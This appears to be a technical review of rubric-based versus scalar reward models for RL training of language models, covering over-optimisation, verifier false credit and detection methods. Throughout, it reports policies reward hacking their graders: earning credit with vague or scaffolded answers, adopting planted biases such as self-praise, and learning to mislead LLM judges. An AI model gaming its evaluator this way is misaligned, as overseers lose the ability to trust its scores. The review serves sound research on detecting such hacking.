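Training the scalar model on Gemini's pairs as well as the policy's own raised the win rate by 3.9 points but did not change the HealthBench score. Adding one great pair to the prompt-only rubrics raised the win rate by 4.8 points and the HealthBench score by 0.016. So by win rate, the scalar model gained nearly as much from Gemini's responses as the rubrics did. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the flat HealthBench score that the extra pairs taught the scalar model to reward features that raise a language-model judge's ratings without improving the answers.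 That conclusion depends on HealthBench being a neutral test.

### Two measures that may favour rubrics

HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics. It has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Zhang and colleagues treat the score as an objective measure of ability. But unlike training with a scalar reward model, training a policy to cover lists of explicit medical points also trains it for the format of the test.

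Gains on such a test may not carry over to other kinds of judgement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric-trained policy that beat its starting model when judges applied the rubric but lost when they compared the responses without it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the best rubrics also had the highest win rate when GPT-4.1 compared responses without seeing a rubric.

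GPT-4.1 had written the rubrics, though. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement, following Gao and colleagues' use of a gold model, so that disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge wouldn't obscure the effect of refinement. It works well for comparing rubrics but is less fair to the scalar models, even though GPT-4.1 labelled their training pairs too. A label shows only which of two responses GPT-4.1 preferred, while a rubric can list a dozen of its reasons, often including the correct answer.

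The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, also comes from the same family as the judge, so the two may share blind spots. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a rubric-trained policy gained 17.7 points on coverage and lost 8.2 on criteria written by physicians when the judge came from the training verifier's family. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, the policy gained only 5.5 points on coverage and lost 28.1 on the physicians' criteria.

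### Differences in data and model strength

The verifier was probably much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used as the scalar grader. Two other experiments suggest that a more capable verifier may give only a fairly small advantage. *QUBRIC* kept its rubrics fixed and varied the model that applied them during training. A 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with a leading commercial model. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of several sizes, giving each judge either a rubric or a plain request for a rating. The policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without. The rubric helped most, by 0.047, when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither experiment included a scalar reward model, so the effect of verifier strength on Zhang and colleagues' comparison is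 still unknown.

The scalar models also started from Llama, while the policy started from Qwen. Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different lineage than the policy tended to train weaker policies, even when they ranked the starting policy's responses well.

The amount and variety of data also differed. The best rubrics drew on sixteen source models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on four comparisons per prompt. The scalar models were trained on at most one pair per prompt from Gemini and one from the policy. A scalar model trained on four pairs per prompt from the same sixteen sources would be a closer match.

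Even 20,000 such pairs would be a small collection for a scalar model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained successful scalar models on other systems' responses, using up to 20 million samples. They argue that specialised fields such as medicine rarely have that much data, and that a rubric can express general principles from a few examples. Saying that rubrics need less data is a weaker claim than saying that scalar models can't use responses from other systems. Rubrics also require GPT-4.1 to write a new one for every new training prompt, while a finished scalar model can grade responses to any prompt.

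Aouad and colleagues point out that the KL divergence at which true quality peaks depends on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on. Training against a scalar model built on 5,000 comparisons may therefore need to stop early. If the shared settings took the policy past its peak, the table understates how well that scalar model could have done with a shorter run or a stronger penalty.

### Other subjects and longer runs

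Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on two sets of general prompts and one set of finance prompts, but without scalar reward models. The finance set had only 1,147 training prompts. The last column comes from PRBench, another benchmark that scores answers with expert-written rubrics.

| Training | Filtered prompts, win rate (%) | LMArena prompts, win rate (%) | Finance, win rate (%) | PRBench-Finance |
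|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 0.174 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 0.222 |
| Rubric, prompt only | 31.3 | 29.7 | 37.2 | 0.269 |
| Rubric, one good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 39.1 | 0.269 |
| Rubric, one great pair | 36.8 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 0.284 |
| Rubric, four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 48.9 | 0.296 |
| Rubric, four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 0.302 |

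The paper reports 42.24% on LMArena for one great pair, the same as the finance result beside it, so the figure may be a copying error. Otherwise, refinement helps throughout, with the largest gains in finance. Drawing on diverse models adds a point or less in these three sets, compared with 3.0 points in medicine, so the evidence for diversity comes mostly from the medical prompts.

On general prompts, imitation beat the prompt-only rubrics on the filtered set and matched them on the LMArena set. In finance, every rubric did much better than imitation.

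Zhang and colleagues extended the medical and finance runs to see when quality would start to fall. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics refined with a single pair, the win rate and benchmark score peaked early and then dropped quickly. Rubrics refined with several diverse pairs kept both measures high for much longer, but over-optimisation eventually appeared. The order of decline fits their theory that errors among the best responses do the most damage. But the curves include only rubrics, so they don't show whether quality would have fallen sooner with a scalar model.

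*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar decline after training a policy on medical prompts and testing it on HealthBench-Hard. The gold score, its measure of true quality, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. In a science version, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Over the last 200 steps, the policies' scores on their own training prompts averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science.

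### The same judge with and without a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes a run in which the same judge grades responses without explicit criteria, a control that Zhang and colleagues' experiment lacks. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. Unlike the reinforcement learning runs above, DPO samples no new responses during training.

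They sampled two responses from the starting policy to each of 130,000 instructions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored every response on every checklist item from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 scores per item. For items that code can check, such as whether a text contains a keyword, they averaged the model's score with a program's result. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and labelled the response with the higher weighted total as chosen.

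For the scalar comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B to pick the better response in each pair, and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in score. In the control, the 72-billion-parameter judge rated each response 25 times with almost the same instructions but no checklist.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
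|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a response follows precise instructions, and the last two compare answers to general requests. (Skywork's IFEval average should probably be 76.4, going by the four scores behind it.)

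The control separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of a large judge. The policy trained on the 72-billion-parameter judge's plain ratings did worse than the starting policy on all five benchmarks, and the checklist policy beat the plain-ratings policy by 3.4 to 8.0 points. This suggests that the judge's general ability doesn't explain the checklists' success, because its plain ratings should then have worked almost as well. The programs explain only part of the difference. When Viswanathan and colleagues removed them, the checklist policy's FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 73.8, still 3.5 points above the plain-ratings policy.

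Whether checklists beat scalar reward models depends on the benchmark. Checklists won on the three instruction-following benchmarks, but their lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench was only 0.6 points, and InFoBench itself resembles a checklist because it breaks an instruction into separate requirements. IFEval avoids this overlap because programs check the responses, but the checklist policy improved on the starting policy there by only 1.3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise. Skywork beat checklists by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, and by 4.4 points after a correction for response length, so long answers don't explain its whole lead. It also led by half a point on Arena-Hard.

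Viswanathan and colleagues' results also depended on how they wrote the checklists. A policy trained with checklists written from the instruction alone did no better than the starting policy on IFEval and gained 1.4 points on FollowBench, compared with 3.9 points when the checklists were based on sample responses.

These runs are a weak test of drift because each grader compared only the starting policy's responses, before training began. The policy therefore could not learn to exploit the grader's errors on new responses. The failures that Gao and colleagues measured arise when a grader keeps scoring responses that optimisation has made unusual. Even so, in early experiments some policies wrote high-level overviews of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request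 directly.

Two later papers used the same training method and report higher scores than the checklists on IFEval but slightly lower ones on InFoBench. *OpenRubrics* (2025) reports 79.5 on IFEval and 83.0 on InFoBench with Rubric-RM, its rubric-based grader, and Xu and colleagues report 80.4 and 83.7 with Rubric-ARM. The scalar results in *OpenRubrics* match Viswanathan and colleagues' almost exactly, including the doubtful Skywork average, and Xu and colleagues took most of their baselines from *OpenRubrics*. All three comparisons therefore seem to rest on the same few scalar runs, so the later two do not independently confirm an advantage over scalar models.

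Xu and colleagues also repeated the procedure for several rounds, which raised the scores to 80.8 and 85.0. This is somewhat closer to a test of drift, and quality was still improving, but a few rounds fall far short of the hundreds of steps after which over-optimisation appeared in the longer rubric runs.

### Rubrics against plain ratings

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes no learned scalar reward model, though it is often cited as evidence that rubrics beat other rewards. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with 1-to-10 ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave with or without seeing a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, so the judge graded new responses as the policy changed.

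In the main experiments, the best rubric method improved on ratings without a reference answer by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in relative terms. The gains over ratings with a reference answer were small. The GPQA result is useful because covering extra points doesn't raise a multiple-choice score. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini was also the evaluation judge, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes could have benefited from them again in the test.

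A smaller experiment shows how much of the benefit comes from the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reference answer | Plain rating (%) | Rating with a rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 23.9 | 32.0 |
| Available to the judge or the rubric writer | 31.7 | 35.9 |

A rubric added 8.1 points without reference answers and 4.2 points with them. The two aids partly overlap, since the judge can learn from either what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubrics beat ratings with a reference answer by 0.3 points. With 1,000 test prompts, that difference is too small to support their claim that it is significant. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8%, slightly below the best synthetic ones.

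A strong rubric writer's extra knowledge doesn't seem to explain the whole benefit. In a similar experiment with slightly more training prompts, rubrics that Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote without reference answers gave 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o's rubrics and 23.9% for plain ratings. But using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using prompt-specific rubrics, so the specific content of the criteria seems to matter more than the checklist format.

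The best overall results came from implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a single rating, so they don't test whether separate yes-or-no checks make a reward insensitive to style.

### Replacing the reward in a much larger policy

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of comparison with a policy of 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. They kept the starting policy and training data fixed and changed only the reward. The pointwise rubrics score each response separately. The pairwise version picks one response at random as an anchor and compares the others with it. For each comparison, a judge model notes the differences, writes weighted criteria about them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2.

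| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Pointwise rubrics | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Pairwise rubrics | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

Pointwise rubrics, the kind Zhang and colleagues used, beat the scalar model by one point on average. That lead comes entirely from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. On the other four benchmarks, pointwise rubrics average 74.4 and the scalar model averages 74.6. Pairwise rubrics still lead by 1.0 points on those four, mostly because of IFScale, a test of following many instructions at once.

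Jia and colleagues label the scalar baseline only as a "Scalar Reward Model", so it is hard to know how strong it was. The rubric judge had 235 billion parameters, ran on 128 GPUs and took up 45% of each training step. The team trained a single policy for 149 steps, fewer than the roughly 240 steps after which quality began to fall in *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also reports better policies when the rubric writer can see the responses. A policy trained with rubrics from the paper's 8-billion-parameter writer beat one trained with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and one trained with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter writer. Both results support using criteria that change with the responses rather than a fixed list, which a policy could learn to exploit.

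### Equal training is not equal optimisation

Two policies that train for the same number of steps may end up at very different distances from the starting policy. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), grades a group of responses to each prompt and turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

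Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a scalar model scores eight of sixteen responses 2.31 and the other eight 2.30, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if a rubric had given half the group full marks and the other half zero. If a rubric gives all sixteen the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on that prompt.

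Scalar models almost never give two responses exactly the same score, so they can keep changing a policy over trivial differences long after tied rubric scores have stopped changing it. A rubric-trained policy might then look better after the same number of steps because it has moved less. It could also move more and look worse, since a new criterion that separates the tied responses can restart the movement. Zhang and colleagues plot their long runs against training steps, so we don't know how far the policies moved.

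No published experiment appears to have trained the same starting model separately against a rubric and a scalar reward model, to the same KL divergence, and had an independent judge compare the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varies the KL penalty, but only for rubric-based rewards. A decisive test would save each policy at regular intervals, measure its divergence from the starting model, and compare versions that had moved equally far. The judges could be people, or a model from a family that had not written the rubrics, labelled the pairs or checked the criteria. Training would have to continue until the quality of both policies fell, because a shorter test would miss the stage at which scalar reward models are supposed to fail first.

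## When does the grading model credit criteria that a response does not meet?

If the grading model marks a criterion as met when it isn't, the response gets credit it shouldn't, even if the criterion is well chosen. This error does more harm in training than in a test on fixed responses, because training makes the kinds of responses that get false credit more common.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tracked false credit in four GRPO training runs, each starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts, all with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. The training settings were otherwise identical.

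Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same policy responses as the verifier, using the same rubrics. The panel's scores did not influence training. Any gap between the panel's scores and the verifier's therefore comes from different judgments about whether a response met the criteria.

### What 83% agreement leaves out

To choose the two verifiers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the panel's majority vote on the starting model's responses to 1,000 prompts in each subject. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria. But the starting model met only about a quarter of the medical rubrics' weight, so the verifier should have rejected most criteria. If it wrongly accepts even a small share of those, the mistakes can make up a large share of the credit it gives.

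The last column of this table is a rough estimate. It combines the error rates with the panel's scores for the starting model, which were 0.25 in medicine and 0.30 in science.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with panel (%) | False credit, share of all criteria (%) | False credit, share of credited criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | about 37 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | about 18 |
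| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | about 43 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 5.5 | about 17 |

Before any training, more than a third of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited in medicine were probably unmet. Some other candidate graders were much worse. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave false credit on 37.1% of all medical criteria, not just of those it credited.

### How false credit grew as the policy drifted

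To follow the errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. Their exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel judges say that the response does not meet the criterion. Take an invented prompt about treating a sprained ankle:

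| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, last checkpoint | Verifier, now | Panel judges who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends resting the ankle | 3 | met | met | 3 |
| Recommends both ice and compression | 3 | not met | met | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | not met | met | 3 |
| Explains why raising the leg reduces swelling | 1 | not met | met | 1 |

The last three credits are new and weigh 6 in total. The three judges unanimously reject only the credit for ice and compression, which weighs 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/6, or 50%. Two of the judges also reject the last criterion, so counting majority rejections would raise the rate to 67%. Requiring unanimous rejection therefore makes the measure conservative.

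With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Both policies started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

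The rubrics and the verifier stayed the same throughout each run, and only the responses changed. This looks like the way scalar reward models fail when the policy drifts. The medical rate at the first checkpoint is close to the 37% estimated from the starting errors, which suggests that the rise came later, with training.

The rate could also rise even if the verifier's accuracy stayed constant. Once a policy reliably meets a criterion, the credit for it is no longer new and drops out of the calculation. The remaining criteria are those whose verdicts keep changing between checkpoints, and the verifier may judge these badly. The flat rates with GPT-OSS-120B suggest that this is not the whole explanation, but those policies were still improving, so real gains kept entering the calculation.

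HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, show that the weak verifier also reduced the policy's quality somewhat. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as 25% of the gain, though its printed scores give about 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. Even the weakly graded policy finished well above its starting point, so the main harm was that improvement stopped early.

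Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with about 3,200 human expert verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts met and unmet criteria equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored within that range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be disagreement between equally good graders. The contrast with GPT-4o-mini is more reliable, because that model scored below the whole panel. But the experts had graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not optimised against a rubric, so the panel's accuracy on rubric-optimised responses is untested.

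A capable verifier does not guarantee safety from reward hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that judges that did not reason before answering easily led to reward hacking, and that policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by learning to mislead language-model judges. GPT-OSS-120B was steady as a verifier over about 475 steps, but it may not remain so against a policy trained for longer or in another way.

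### New prompts and new criteria

The untreated run in *Rubric Dropout* suggests that false credit persists on prompts and criteria the policy has never seen, so quirks in particular rubrics are probably not its only cause. The run trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, which has different prompts and criteria. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded each response, with Claude's score as the reference.

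In this run, the reference score fell after about step 240 while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. That gap covers every criterion, not just newly credited ones, so verdicts that flip back and forth can't explain why it grew.

At step 600, the two judges gave these verdicts on criteria with positive weight, for the medical policy and for a second one trained and tested on science questions:

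| Share of criteria | Medicine (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini accepts | 87.7 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts | 48.7 | 46.0 |
| Only GPT-4o-mini accepts | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Claude judged that nearly half of the criteria GPT-4o-mini credited were not met. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false credits rather than false rejections, with a ratio of about 17 to 1 on medical responses in the table above. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their starting model's medical responses, it wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different policies, rubrics and references, but training would produce this kind of shift. It reinforces responses that receive false credit and discourages those that are wrongly denied it,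 so false credits should become common and false rejections rare.

Smaller policies received more false credit. In medicine, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but Claude rejected, averaged over steps 400 to 600, was 40.4% for the policy with 8 billion parameters, 47.1% for the one with 4 billion, and 57.6% for the one with 1.7 billion. A weaker policy can learn to sound as if it covers a point more easily than it can learn the point itself.

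*Rubric Dropout* describes the late responses as mostly scaffolding, with repeated headers and placeholder lists that satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. In science, every late response hit the length limit, so some of the 22-point fall in the science reference score may come from answers being cut off.

A fixed bias in Claude could not explain why its score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose, but a bias that changed with the policy could. For example, Claude might judge template-like answers too harshly, which would lower its score if the policy produced more of them. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its two-judge test cannot rule out such a bias.

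### Which requirements the verifier overlooks

Mahmoud and colleagues also classified all 53,447 cases of false credit from their four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each case in one sentence, based on the criterion and the judges' stated reasons, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types, each with two variants.

The table gives an example of each variant, with invented responses. The criteria are shortened from a RubricHub rubric printed in *Rubric Dropout*. The rubric is for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers.

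| Type and variant | Share of cases (%) | Criterion | Response that might get false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound: one part missing | 32.9 | Explains that older children rarely get it because the bone widens and the ligament strengthens | "The ligament gets stronger with age." |
| Partial compound: too few items | 3.1 | Lists at least three anatomical factors | A list of two factors |
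| Implied content: claim never stated | 17.9 | Says that it is much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | "It mostly affects toddlers." |
| Implied content: no supporting reason | 16.6 | Links the risk to loose ligaments and skeletal development | "Young children are most at risk." |
| Imprecise match: related concept | 8.3 | Identifies the condition as a partial dislocation of the radial head | "It is a sprain of the elbow." |
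| Imprecise match: right topic only | 21.1 | Gives the peak age as 2 to 3 years | "It peaks in early childhood." |

Compound criteria that the response met only in part made up 36.0% of cases, even though the verifier's instructions were to accept a criterion only if the response met every part. The instructions made an exception for lists introduced by words like "such as" or "including", where one example is enough. Verifiers may have applied that exception too broadly.

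Several of the invented responses are true statements on the right subject but fail because they are less specific than the criterion requires. A policy can therefore earn credit across the whole rubric by learning to mention many points in general terms, even if it gets none of the specifics right and uses no flattery or decorative formatting.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this as a sign of basic limits in checking rubrics with language models. Their method may also have contributed to the uniformity, because they instructed GPT-5.4 to name the structural requirement that the verifier had failed to enforce, without mentioning the subject matter. An explanation such as "the response sounded confident"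 would not fit that instruction, so the categories can't be used to tell how often tone or layout changed the verdict.

A verifier can also give undeserved credit when it applies each criterion correctly. If a response recommends the wrong drug but gives the dose that would be correct for the right drug, a verifier that checks the drug and dose separately still credits the dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites the term "false credit propagation" for credit given to a criterion whose prerequisite is unmet.

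### Deleting the content that earned the credit

When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show what the verifier responded to. Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this in *MetaRubric* by editing responses. They studied what they call Vacuous Credit, in which a judge credits a criterion even though the required information or action is missing.

In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the grading model marks the criterion as met.

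Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both cases the training reward rose while the scores that three stronger models gave on new prompts fell. They then took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything the criterion required and kept the generic statements, and the other did the reverse. The judge then graded the edited versions.

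| Judge | Credit kept without the required content (%) | Credit kept without generic statements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8 | 95.0 |

The required content affected the verdicts much less than it should have. Removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's verdicts by only 11 points more than removing filler did. For GPT-5.4-mini the difference was 25 points, which is better, but most of the credit remained.

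Some of the original credit was presumably false already, so those responses had no required content to remove, but this can't explain the whole result. Suppose half of the credit was false and survived as often as credit did when filler was removed. The genuine half would still have to survive about 71% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 45% with GPT-5.4-mini to produce the overall figures. GPT-5.5 may also have left hints of the deleted content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

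Under GRPO, false credit changes what a policy learns only when responses in the same group receive different amounts of it. Suppose four responses to a prompt deserve rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The weakest has an advantage of about −1.4. If false credit raises its reward to 0.7, its advantage becomes +1, so training makes it more likely instead of less. The advantages of the two responses at 0.6 fall from 0 to −1, although their rewards have not changed.

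The same arithmetic limits how much one grading error can change a policy. Once every response in the group gets the false credit, the reward no longer reinforces the behavior that earned it. The reward doesn't reinforce the missing content either, so a response that asks where the patient is gains nothing over one that doesn't.

### Which biases does a policy find?

In ordinary training, a verifier's biases are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one known bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response with the rubric, and a second judge looks for a single superficial feature. The reward is

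reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features were particular words, a rigid three-part format, warm closing phrases, and praise for the response's own quality. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. They dated the start of exploitation to the point where the reward had clearly pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

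In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began, the odds ratio between having the feature and being successful was 0.53. The odds of finding the feature in a successful response were therefore about half those in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 would mean that successful and unsuccessful responses were equally likely to have it.

| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
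|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing phrases | – | not seen |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | – | not seen |

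Policies found a bias sooner when the feature was at least as common in good responses as in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work it accompanies. A scalar reward model learns to favor length from preference pairs in much the same way, but in these runs the policy, rather than the grader, learned the association. There were only six runs, however, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature was to begin with. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of exploitation in two runs to the feature's rarity, which might also explain why exploitation began late in some of the others.

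How quickly the feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. In most runs, its prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, but the three-part format spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. Both patterns held with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0.

The exploitation made the policy worse at following instructions. On IFBench, which tests this ability, the starting model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct raised the score to 33.3 without a planted bias but lowered it to 23.7 with the self-praise bias. The decline did not show up on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. The self-praising policy scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias.

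A bonus of 0.5 is worth as much as half the rubric, and few real verifiers are likely to have such a strong and simple preference. CHERRL therefore shows how a policy responds to a superficial bias in its verifier, but not how common such biases are.

### Spotting the decline without a stronger judge

The reward keeps rising while the policy exploits the grader, so a developer cannot use it to detect the problem. A panel of three frontier models can detect it, but running all three on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early responses with late ones using only the training log, which contains prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores. Across their six exploited runs, the agent's estimate of the step at which exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged each checkpoint separately flagged no exploitation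 in three of the six.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalisation gap. It compares the policy with itself, with and without the rubric in view:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric in view.
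3. Compute the same average with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all responses.

If the averages are −0.50 with the rubric and −0.65 without it, the gap is −0.15. A gap near zero means the policy already answers much as it would if given the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates a per-token KL divergence between the policy's response distributions with and without the rubric.

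The measure works because the policy follows a rubric far better when it is shown the rubric. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the medical criteria as instructions, and 0.25 when it was not. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised responses written without the criteria above 0.38. Responses written with the criteria stayed good throughout the runs, so they are a stable target.

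In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate anyway, so the turning points are better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, and its best value always came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The verifier's own reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. Response length doesn't explain the pattern, since responses grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

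The benefit of stopping on time was modest. Across medical policies of three sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of panel score, while choosing it by the gap lost at most 0.13%. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Because the gap is measured against an ideal response written to the rubric, it can close steadily while the policy learns to satisfy a rubric that leaves out something important.

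## Can a response meet more criteria and still be worse?

A verifier can mark every criterion correctly and still give the higher reward to the worse response, because a rubric covers only what its author wrote down. For example, the prompt might be "How do I stop a nosebleed?" Response A is three sentences long and correct. Response B makes every point in the rubric, but also falsely claims that aspirin helps blood to clot and that most nosebleeds start in the sinuses. Taking aspirin could make the bleeding last longer.

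| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to pinch the soft part of the nose for at least ten minutes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to lean forward | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to get help if the bleeding lasts more than 30 minutes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Names dry air as a common cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor about frequent nosebleeds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| States that the answer does not replace medical advice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
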